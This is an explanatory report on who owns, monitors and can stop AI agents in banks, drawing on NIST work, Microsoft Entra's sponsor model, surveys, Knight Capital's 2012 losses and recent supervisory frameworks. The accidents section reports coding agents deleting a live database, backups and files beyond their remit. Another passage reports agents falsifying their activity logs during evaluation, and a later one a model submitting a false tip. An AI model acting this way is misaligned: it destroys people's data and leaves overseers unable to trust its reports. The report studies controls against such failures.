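If an agent signs in with a loan officer's password and makes a payment, the bank's log shows that the officer made it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write in *Back to the Future* that people commonly share their passwords with agents. They argue that an agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. They also warn about agents that employees run on their own computers, which are hard to include in a central register.

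*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the organization that deployed it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares this to license plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. Linking an agent to a person can be useful even if that person is not fully responsible for what the agent did, since a manager who reviewed its work or the company may share the responsibility. The bank could also keep the link private, showing an applicant that a real person answers for the agent without giving that person's name.

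NIST has yet to settle how such identities should work. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies what information an agent's identity must include and whether it should be permanent or last for one task. They also asked how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses. Its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of them and is still inviting comments. (The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI", but it means the same systems.)

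### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft's register

Companies are already building registers of agents without waiting for NIST. Microsoft now includes one, called Entra Agent ID, in Entra, its widely used system for controlling who can sign in to a company's software and what they can do there. The register holds an identity for each agent and a template, called a "blueprint", from which a company can create several identities.

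Microsoft's terms differ from those in banking. An "owner" is a technical administrator who manages an agent's settings and credentials, and an agent need not have one. A "sponsor" is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs the agent. Every agent identity and blueprint must have at least one sponsor at creation. The sponsor is therefore the closest equivalent of a bank's model owner, and a bank that searched Entra for "owners" would find technical administrators instead of the people accountable for its agents.

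A sponsor can disable an agent without asking a technician, but cannot change its settings. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that a sponsor also cannot turn a disabled agent back on. This division is sensible for a bank because the head of personal lending can stop the lending agent as soon as she sees a bad payment, and someone who can examine its settings has to agree before it restarts. But if she only wants to lower its spending limit, she has to find a technical owner or an administrator.

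A bank can easily meet the sponsor requirement without making anyone accountable. If an employee creates an agent and names no sponsor, Entra normally makes that employee the sponsor, so a junior developer could end up sponsoring an agent that approves loans. A group can also be a sponsor, which brings back the problem of a department where everyone waits for somebody else to act. Guest users can be sponsors too, so a vendor's employee could be an agent's only sponsor. A bank that wants every agent to have a sufficiently senior internal owner has to add that rule itself.

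### When the sponsor leaves

When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager responsible for the agent, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. This keeps the sponsor field in the register filled, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that agents "silently transfer" if the company has not set up notices to managers and co-sponsors. If three analysts who each sponsor five agents leave in the same month, their manager becomes responsible for 15 agents, perhaps without being notified.

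The register can also list a sponsor who has left the bank. Semperis, which sells security software for identity systems, points out that an agent still appears to have a sponsor after that sponsor's account is disabled. A count of empty sponsor fields will therefore miss these agents. The bank should compare its sponsors with a list of active employees, as it would with the owners of its models, and ask each new sponsor to accept the agent explicitly.

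### Permissions and expiry dates

Entra lets a company bundle an agent's permissions into an "access package", which someone must approve and which can expire. The sponsor receives a warning before the package expires. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: the whole agent would stop on a set date unless someone renewed it. Each agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, and only the permissions the purpose requires. The paper's argument is that an agent has an instruction but not the reason for it, so it keeps running after the person who wanted the work has moved on.

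Suppose an analyst sets up an agent in January to offer payment holidays to customers affected by a flood, then changes jobs in March. If the bank reassigns the agent to her manager in the register, the agent may still be offering payment holidays in December. An expiry date of 30 April would stop it unless someone decided that the bank still needed it. The bank would have to revoke the agent's credentials as well as close its register entry, because the agent could keep running with a permanent key.

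Expiry dates also have drawbacks. If a fraud-monitoring agent expires during a holiday, nobody may be watching for fraud, so the bank needs early warnings and a fallback. Renewals can also become a formality. With a 90-day limit, the 30 agents in the earlier example would need about 120 renewals a year, which is manageable. A bank with 3,000 agents would have about 12,000, and many owners would approve them without reviewing them. A bank could set short limits for agents that move money and longer ones for agents that only draft internal notes.

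*Who Can Say No?* also recommends that the software monitoring an agent, never the agent itself, keep the record of what the agent did. It cites a July 2026 case in which agents under evaluation falsified their activity logs. An owner should therefore not renew an agent based on its own reports.

### How many agents have no owner

Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell products for managing agents or computer systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, ran three surveys for such companies: one for Strata (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), one for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and one sponsored by Aembit and reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). Ivanti (2026) and Okta, in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), reported their own surveys.

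| Survey | Company behind it, and what it sells | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | Strata, identity software | 285 IT and security staff | 21% keep a real-time register of agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Token Security, security for agents' identities | 418 IT and security staff | 82% had found unknown agents in the past year |
| Baron, January 2026 | Aembit, access management for agents | 228 IT and security staff | 9% have no clear owner of agents' access |
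| Ivanti, early 2026 | Ivanti, IT management software | 1,500 IT staff | 85% say every agent in IT has a named owner |
| Okta, 2026 | Okta, identity software | More than 300 security executives | Fewer than half can confidently say where their agents are |

Strata and Token Security also helped write the questions for their surveys. None of the five surveys was specifically about banks, which may do better because they already keep lists of models.

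The 82% figure counts organizations, not agents, so a company with 1,000 registered agents and one unknown agent counts the same as one with ten registered and 500 unknown. The more revealing result from the same survey is that 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. Because the two figures add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have been highly confident despite having found unknown agents. Some may have become confident after cleaning up, but 41% of respondents had found unknown agents more than once, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

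The Strata survey's full results are less alarming. Besides the 21% with a real-time register, another 32% kept records that they updated less often, and only 8% had no register, according to a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance. Most of the rest planned to build one within a year. A week-old register may be good enough for agents that rarely change, but it will miss an agent created on Monday and deleted on Thursday.

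Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) overstates the result of the Aembit survey with its answer, "At most companies, nobody knows". Only 9% of respondents reported no clear owner, while the others named various teams, most often security (28%). The question was about which team decides how agents sign in and what they can reach, so it doesn't show how many agents lack a named person. The answers about identity are more worrying. At 43% of organizations some agents used shared accounts, and at 31% some used a human's identity. Only 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

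Ivanti's survey bears most directly on named ownership. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* reports that 85% of the IT staff surveyed said every agent and automated workflow in their department had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said this accountability held up in practice. Both figures are opinions, and respondents may have interpreted "in practice" differently. The 85% can also cover only agents that respondents knew about. Still, the gap suggests that recording an owner's name is easier than making accountability work in practice.

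### Finding the agents that are missing

Inventories miss agents in much the same way they miss spreadsheets. In the Token Security survey, 51% of respondents said that unknown agents commonly appeared in places where staff write their own scripts and automations. Another 40% pointed to online software with automation built in. In that case, a department may have bought an ordinary product to which the vendor later added an agent. A contributor to American Banker says banks should also check browser extensions and employees' personal accounts.

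*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports near-universal agreement among practitioners that companies need a list of their agents and the agents' owners before they can explain what the agents do. But a bank that asks departments to report their agents will learn only about those that somebody remembers and is willing to declare. It can find others by comparing the register with records kept for other purposes, such as bills, sign-in logs and lists of active keys. If the vendor's bill shows requests from 37 keys and the register contains 30 agents with one key each, the bank has seven keys to explain. Some may belong to abandoned tests. If nobody claims a key after a short warning, the bank can switch it off and see whether anyone objects. Comparing records will not reveal two agents that share a key, which is another reason to give each agent its own.

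## Who can control software that acts on its own

A bank's register lists each agent's owner, but the owner can prevent harm only if they learn of a fault in time and have the authority to stop the agent. Trading firms have long faced the same problem with software that buys and sells shares without a person approving each order. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. Regulators now have detailed rules on who may approve trading software and who can switch it off. Those rules are the closest precedent in finance for AI agents, though an agent can do much more than place orders.

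### The market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. Under the rule, brokers that send orders directly to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block mistaken orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule had applied for more than a year when Knight's software failed, so the firm already had a senior person who answered for its controls.

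### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones for the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, traces the trouble to a SMARS function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, nine years before the losses, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after it had filled the customer's order.

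In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting, to activate the new code. From 27 July its technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

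At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. From 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

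Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts as soon as the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected unmatched trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

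The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. More orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute during the fault. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

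### What a named owner could have changed

Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have said that the controls did comply. The chief executive didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake, and all of them believed that the firm was complying. None of the reviews behind the nine certificates considered whether the router might malfunction.

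An owner closer to the router could have done more, mostly before 1 August. She could have had Power Peg deleted at any time in nine years. She could have asked a second technician to check the eight servers, which the SEC thought could have prevented the whole event. She could also have asked for an automatic limit like the one Knight already had elsewhere, which shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they broke their profit-and-loss limits.

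The router's owner might still have missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 a different trading desk at Knight left test data in its system after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million the following Monday. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. She would have had little reason to study another desk's accident, so the firm also needed someone who looked across all its systems.

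Once trading began, she could have done less to limit the losses. If she had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would still have lost about $51 million at the average rate of loss. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second, and only an automatic control could have acted that fast.

She might also have hesitated. The router normally accounted for at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, and disconnecting it would have held up real customers' orders. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so anyone who disconnected the router in the first few minutes would have been guessing.

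Firms still make mistakes when they install new code. In *A failure of implementation*, Forlini (2026) describes how IT teams rushed to patch security flaws that AI had found, and how some of the patches caused outages.

### Later rules on trading algorithms

In 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees US brokers, proposed a rule requiring the people responsible for trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which generally means passing an exam. The rule covers staff who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm, and those who supervise or direct that work from day to day (FINRA, 2016). FINRA announced the final rule that June in Regulatory Notice 16-21, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FINRA Adopts Rule Relating to Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2016).

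Mondaq's *Registration Of Associated Persons With Algorithmic Trading Responsibilities* gives the example of a lead developer who must register after discussing a strategy with the head trader and then supervising the programmers. The SEC explained in its notice of the proposal that the rule excludes software that only passes whole orders to an exchange. Knight's router split orders, so the rule would probably have covered its lead developers. It probably wouldn't have covered the technician who missed the eighth server, because the technician was installing code, not designing it. Registration tests people's knowledge and identifies them to the regulator, but it doesn't give them the power to stop anything.

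The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) deals much more with daily operation. Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Several of its requirements match what went wrong at Knight:

| At Knight | Under the European regulation |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the technician's work | Someone chosen by senior management reviews each material change first, and the firm records who made and approved it |
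| Staff ignored 97 emails | The system raises alerts within five seconds, and both the trader in charge and an independent risk team watch trading live |
| The $2 million limit blocked nothing | The firm automatically blocks orders that endanger its risk limits |
| The router repeated orders without end | After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on |
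| Staff had no guidance on disconnecting | The firm can cancel all its unfilled orders at once and has a policy for doing so |

The regulation calls the last of these powers "kill functionality". A firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order, since otherwise it can't stop one without stopping them all. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), has clarified that the firm need not build a single button that cancels everything. The power covers only unfilled orders, so at Knight it would have prevented further trades but left the firm with the millions of trades it had already made.

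In Britain, the PRA (2018) also expects each algorithm to have assigned owners who are accountable for its "use and performance", the phrase the 2011 US guidance used for model owners. It expects an owner for each risk control and for the kill switch too. A firm must keep a list of its controls as well as its algorithms, showing each control's current setting, who can change that setting, and whether the control changes how the algorithm operates or only sends an alert. With such a list, someone at Knight might have noticed that the $2 million limit neither changed how the algorithm operated nor sent an alert.

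These rules give the owner of a trading algorithm much of what the router's owner would have lacked, including fast alerts, automatic limits and an off switch. They suit trading because every order has a price and a quantity, which software can check against limits in a fraction of a second. A bank has no similarly simple test for whether an agent's letter to a customer is misleading.

### Three accidents with AI agents

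PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent misused a root API token, a digital key that gave it broad control of the company's account at Railway, its cloud host. With a single command, it deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later helped recover data and improved its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

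Apparently nobody decided to let the agent delete live data. The agent was supposed to work on a test system, but it could reach a key that also gave access to the live one. The company's founder, Jer Crane, had all the authority and motivation an owner needs, but the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for him to step in. He could have prevented the loss only beforehand, by keeping that key out of the agent's reach or storing backups somewhere else.

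In his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that markets safety faster than it delivers it. He has a point about Railway, since a host can make customers confirm a deletion or wait a day for it. But the rental companies depended on PocketOS, so PocketOS had to answer to them whichever supplier was at fault.

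TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds in September 2026, or about 466 files a second. The developer could in principle have stepped in, but if they had noticed after ten seconds and needed five more to stop the agent, about 7,000 files would already have been deleted. The same developer had let the agent run commands on the machine, had the power to stop it and suffered the loss.

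The next month, an agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the production server and nobody supervising it. Whoever gave it that access made the loss possible, and without a supervisor, nobody could step in to stop it. The production was left without a show to air.

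None of these accidents happened at a bank, and the reports of the last two are less detailed than those on PocketOS. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, and its count can't show how often such accidents happen without a figure for the agents that ran safely. Still, the cases show that an agent can cause serious damage without anyone meaning harm, and faster than its owner can respond.

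### How many alerts one owner can read

Most mistakes take longer than nine seconds to do their damage, and an owner could catch some of them by reviewing what her agents do. Suppose she has forty agents, each taking 500 actions a day, which makes 20,000 actions. Monitoring software flags 2% of them as unusual, and she needs three minutes to investigate each one:

20,000 × 0.02 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a day

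If she can spare four hours, she has time for 80 flags, so the software can flag only 0.4% of the actions.

The bank can reach that figure by setting the software to flag only the most suspicious actions, but it will miss more harmful ones. Suppose 20 of the day's actions are harmful. With 400 flags the software might catch 18 of them, and with 80 flags perhaps 12. The owner would then miss eight harmful actions a day instead of two. Of the 80 flags, 68 would still be false alarms, and after a month of those she might start to skim the flags.

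Five people reviewing for four hours each could handle all 400 flags, and this may be worth the salaries for agents that lend money. The bank can also save time by grouping flags. If 150 come from one badly scanned form, the agent's owner can deal with them together. Or the bank can sort actions by potential harm, so that she sees every payment above $10,000 and only a sample of the rest.

None of this helps if she reads the flags too late. An agent that takes 500 actions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, takes about 21 an hour. If it begins to misread payslips at six in the evening and she opens her flags at nine the next morning, it will have taken more than 300 actions by then. The bank could make flagged actions wait for her approval, but customers would then wait too. If too many actions needed approval, she would end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she had no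 time to consider.

### Chains of agents with different owners

Alerts may also reach the wrong owner. A contributor to American Banker warns that agents work in networks, where one agent's output becomes another's input, so errors spread. The article cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. It doesn't describe the test, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a bank, but it is easy to see how one agent's errors could spread to others.

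Suppose three departments of a bank each have an agent. The fraud agent flags suspicious card payments, the servicing agent freezes the cards, and the complaints agent pays $50 to each customer who complains about a wrongly frozen card. After an update, the fraud agent starts flagging every foreign payment. By noon the bank has frozen 600 cards and paid $20,000 to 400 customers.

The head of complaints probably notices first, because the money comes from her budget. But her agent is working correctly, and if she stops it, customers with frozen cards will get no reply. She needs someone to stop the fraud agent, because she has no authority over it. If she spends 20 minutes checking her own agent before calling the head of servicing, who does the same before calling the head of fraud, that last call comes 40 minutes late.

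A broker faces a similar problem when it lets clients trade through its connection to an exchange. Under the European regulation, the clients' orders must always pass through the broker's own limits. Only the broker can change those limits, and it must be able to cut a client off. If clients pass their access on to their own clients, the broker must be able to tell the flows of orders apart.

A bank could treat its agents the same way. The servicing agent's owner might set a limit of 100 frozen cards an hour, however many the fraud agent requests. She could then contain the fault without any authority over the fraud department. But in a real attack on thousands of cards, the limit would delay protection that customers need, so someone must be able to raise it quickly. The bank also needs one person who can halt the whole process. The European regulation allows a firm to let a blocked order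 through only in exceptional cases, after risk staff have checked it and a designated person has authorized it.

### Depending on a vendor

PocketOS relied on Cursor for the agent, Anthropic for the model and Railway for the servers. Crane could decide which tasks to give the agent, but he couldn't change how Railway handled a deletion. An owner in a bank may likewise need some controls that belong to another company.

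Under European trading rules, a firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible and must know enough about the software to meet its obligations. Under the US registration rule, however, nobody at the broker has to register for an algorithm that an outside company alone designed and built, according to Mondaq's *FINRA To Expand Registration Requirements For Developers Of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. A similar rule for AI agents would not cover many of the agents that banks buy.

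A bank held responsible for an agent's mistakes may also be unable to recover its losses. The American Banker contributor writes that vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, while courts are holding the companies that use the software liable. On those terms, a bank that pays $200,000 a year for an agent and loses $3 million through the agent's mistakes could recover at most $200,000 from the vendor.

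Fortune (2026) reported in July that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has urged companies to build software layers that let them switch between AI providers, and noted that Microsoft sells such layers. Being able to switch gives a bank more bargaining power and a way out if a vendor fails. It is less useful in an emergency, because the bank would have to test the agent again with its new model. To stop an agent immediately, the owner needs a control inside the bank, such as the power to cancel the agent's access to the payment system. A stop button on the vendor's website may fail along with the vendor's other services.

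### Limits that work without the owner

Since an owner will often be too slow, the bank has to build some of her decisions into its systems in advance. The most basic decision is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. If the PocketOS agent could have used only a key for the test system, the same mistake would have damaged only test data. But permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that answers customers may need to read their files and send emails, which also lets it send one customer's file to another.

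Spending caps limit the damage when the agent has to handle money. The bank needs a daily cap, perhaps $1 million, as well as a cap on each payment, because an agent that may lend $20,000 at a time could lend $10 million in a day by making 500 loans. The payment system should count each payment against the daily cap immediately. The European regulation requires firms to count orders against their limits as soon as they send them. At Knight, some trading groups had limits that didn't count orders still waiting to trade. If several agents can pay the same customers, the bank also needs a cap on their combined payments.

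The bank can make some actions reversible. Its systems could hide a deleted file for 30 days before erasing it, or hold a new payee's first payment for an hour. Backups should be somewhere the agent can't reach. A delay helps only if somebody checks the action during it, and a loan applicant who needs money today may go to another lender rather than wait. The bank has to either approve irreversible actions, such as sending a letter, in advance or accept some mistakes.

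Automatic suspension deals with sudden changes. Suppose the lending agent normally makes ten payments an hour. The bank could suspend it automatically if it makes 30 in an hour, until a designated person turns it back on. This would catch an agent that paid everyone twenty times over, but not one that wrongly waived a single fee every hour. It would also stop an agent that was working correctly if an advertisement brought in a rush of customers. If that happens often, staff will want to raise the threshold, and the owner should have to approve the change.

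Suspending an agent can leave a task half done. If it has recorded a loan contract but not yet released the money, the borrower owes the bank for a loan she hasn't received. The PRA expects trading firms to decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders when they use a kill switch, and a bank should do the same for each of its agents' tasks.

### Nadella's emergency brake

On 10 October 2026, Nadella proposed that companies treat every advanced AI model as a possible insider threat. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports his reasoning that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker. Companies already check the identity of employees with this kind of access, limit their privileges and log what they do. Nadella wants companies to do the same for models, with the controls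 outside the model itself. He also called for an "emergency brake" that would let someone with the right authority stop a model at any moment, even halfway through a task.

The brake is one of seven principles he set out. Companies should also contain a model from the start. No model should check its own work, and no important result should depend solely on one model. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. When a system fails, the company should quickly tell those affected. Nadella added that a company using a model remains responsible for it whatever the provider's assurances, the same principle the PRA applied against TSB's chief information officer.

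Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed several incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide case. To prevent similar incidents, a bank can block an agent from contacting anyone outside an approved list, whereas a spending cap would not have stopped the false tip.

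The proposal would give an owner the authority to stop an agent, which Knight's staff lacked clear guidance to use. That authority alone would not have saved PocketOS's database, because nobody could have used it within nine seconds, but containment could have. The comparison with employees also understates the problem in one respect. A dishonest or careless loan officer works at human speed and fears dismissal, while the bank may be running thousands of copies of an agent that has no job to lose. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had been more positive a year earlier, advising companies to treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat", though it also warned that some agents might turn against their users. Microsoft sells systems for managing agents, so it stands to gain if companies take either piece of advice.

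### Who holds the brake

If the lending agent runs day and night, its owner, who works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, will often be off duty when somebody has to stop it. The bank needs at least five people to keep one on duty at all times, before allowing for vacations. Under the European regulation, firms should reduce their dependence on any single person and must test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours. The owner remains accountable for making sure that the person on duty has the alerts, the authority and a working off switch.

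That person also needs a rule for when to stop the agent. Suppose that stopping the lending agent for an hour costs $2,000 in delayed loans, while letting a real fault run for another hour would cost $100,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 2% ($2,000 ÷ $100,000), so the person on duty should act well before knowing the cause. People will hesitate if they expect criticism for every false alarm, so the bank can promise in writing not to penalize anyone for a stop made in good faith.

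Restarting an agent should take longer than stopping it. The PRA expects a trading firm's procedure to identify who may restart its algorithms, and to include regular tests of the kill switch and how fast it works. A bank could test its lending agent this way on a quiet morning. Someone on the rota would stop the agent without warning the rest of the team, and the owner would count the payments that still went out.

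## What bank supervisors ask about AI agents

By June 2026, US examiners were asking banks whether they could shut down their AI systems and who had the authority to do it. The agencies had left AI agents out of their April guidance, so examiners had no agreed standard for judging the answers. State regulators published a guide for their own examiners in September, and the OCC gave its examiners a detailed framework in November. An OCC examiner can now use that framework to ask who owns an agent, but the OCC does not require a bank to have an owner for each one.

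### Examiners' questions in June 2026

The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. It cited three people familiar with the questions, one of whom said that AI came up in every examination.

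A central concern was that a system might do more than the bank intended, or use data without permission. A list of permissions doesn't fully prevent this, because AI models are good at inferring one fact from others. Suppose a bank bars its lending agent from medical records but lets it read applicants' card payments. Monthly payments to a cancer clinic would reveal medical information the bank had tried to exclude, and the agent might offer a smaller loan because of them. The bank could check for this by running the same applications with and without such payments and comparing the offers.

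Examiners also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards, and what the bank would do after a safety breach at a vendor. TSB would have struggled with these questions before its failed migration because it had no direct contracts with the 85 suppliers behind its new system.

All three people mentioned kill switches and who may intervene. According to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), banks had to identify the "specific personnel or roles" with the power to step in and show that they had written backup plans. Identifying a role works well for a duty rota, where a different person takes over every eight hours. But the person on duty who can stop a lending agent may not be the person who answers for its loans, so a bank could give the examiner a complete rota and still have no owner for the agent.

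These accounts come from anonymous sources, because examinations are private. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the OCC did not respond. The framework the OCC published five months later covers much the same subjects, which makes the accounts more believable.

The examiners relied on existing rules and guidance about model risk, vendors and consumer protection. The model risk guidance was awkward to use for agents, because the agencies had excluded agents from it only eight weeks earlier. Examiners could use its ideas but couldn't fault a bank for failing to apply them to an agent. Tolomia reports that JPMorgan Chase was planning to deploy agents later in the year that could work for hours without human intervention. By October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability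 Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

### The state regulators' guide

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state regulators, released its AI Supervisory Framework. Its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the framework as a resource for state examiners who assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), the framework contains questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

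State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, counted without regard to size. JPMorgan Chase's main bank has a national charter, so the OCC supervises it. Still, the state guide fills part of the gap that the April guidance left. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the guide includes generative systems, which federal model risk guidance leaves out. The guide also applies beyond banking, so state examiners could ask a licensed mortgage company about an agent it used to handle applications, while the federal guidance was written for banks.

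### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, on 4 November 2026. The title uses the new federal term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, which an executive order introduced that autumn. The OCC applies the term to both the technology and its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

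The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The right-hand column gives examples of questions an examiner might ask about the lending agent.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may carry out | May it change an interest rate? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | What happens if it pays the wrong person? |
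| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorized, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does the payment system block loans above $20,000? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use | Who reads the alerts, and who answers for the loans? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and repairing failures while critical business continues | Who handles applications while the agent is off? |
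| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did anyone last test the $20,000 limit? |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes each component in more detail. Under the first pillar, a bank may write down what an agent is and is not for, which data and systems it may use, and which actions it may take. The bank may also record who "or what" may start the agent, and when a human should review its work or suspend it. For the lending agent, the bank might record that only the bank's application form can start it, that it may not lend to businesses, and that it must pass any applicant with a foreign income to a loan officer. If the complaints agent requests a loan from it on a customer's behalf, the bank's systems can reject the request.

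The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bad loan made by an agent is still credit risk, and an unlawful refusal is still compliance risk. This prevents the credit department from leaving the agent's loans to an AI team, but it may also spread the losses from one fault across several departments' figures. If a vendor's faulty update costs each of five departments $200,000, the bank has lost $1 million to a single cause. The OCC says it does not mean to imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk", although Morrison Foerster says internal reports may include concentrations.

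### Risk without regard to sophistication

The OCC suggests that banks classify AI by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much deciding and acting the bank hands over to the system. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can start transactions may rank above a sophisticated drafting tool.

Suppose an agent refunds any duplicate card charge of up to $500 that a customer reports. A fault in the bank's mobile app sends 2,000 false reports of $500 charges, and the agent refunds $1 million before anyone reads them. A large AI model that drafts internal memos may make more mistakes, but an employee reads each memo before anything happens. Knight Capital's losses also came from simple, old code that had the authority to send orders to an exchange.

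A bank that relied only on the April guidance could easily miss the refund agent. The guidance doesn't cover it, both because it is an agent and because it is software that only follows fixed rules. Under the OCC's new approach, however, it would be a high priority for examiners.

Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that may affect a system's classification: the consequence of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers and finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, provenance (where a system and its data came from), the scope of permissions, and links to other systems. Sophistication still matters through explainability, since complex models are usually harder to explain, but explainability is only one of the nine.

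Averaging the scores for each factor can make a high-risk agent look fairly safe. If a bank scores each of the nine factors from 1 to 5, an agent that closes customers' accounts and deletes their records might score 5 for consequence, 5 for irreversibility and 1 for everything else, for an average of about 1.9. A better rule would let a very high consequence score set a minimum for the whole classification.

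The classification also has to change with the system. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. If someone connects the memo-drafting model to the email system so that it can send drafts to customers, the risk is much higher even though the model hasn't changed.

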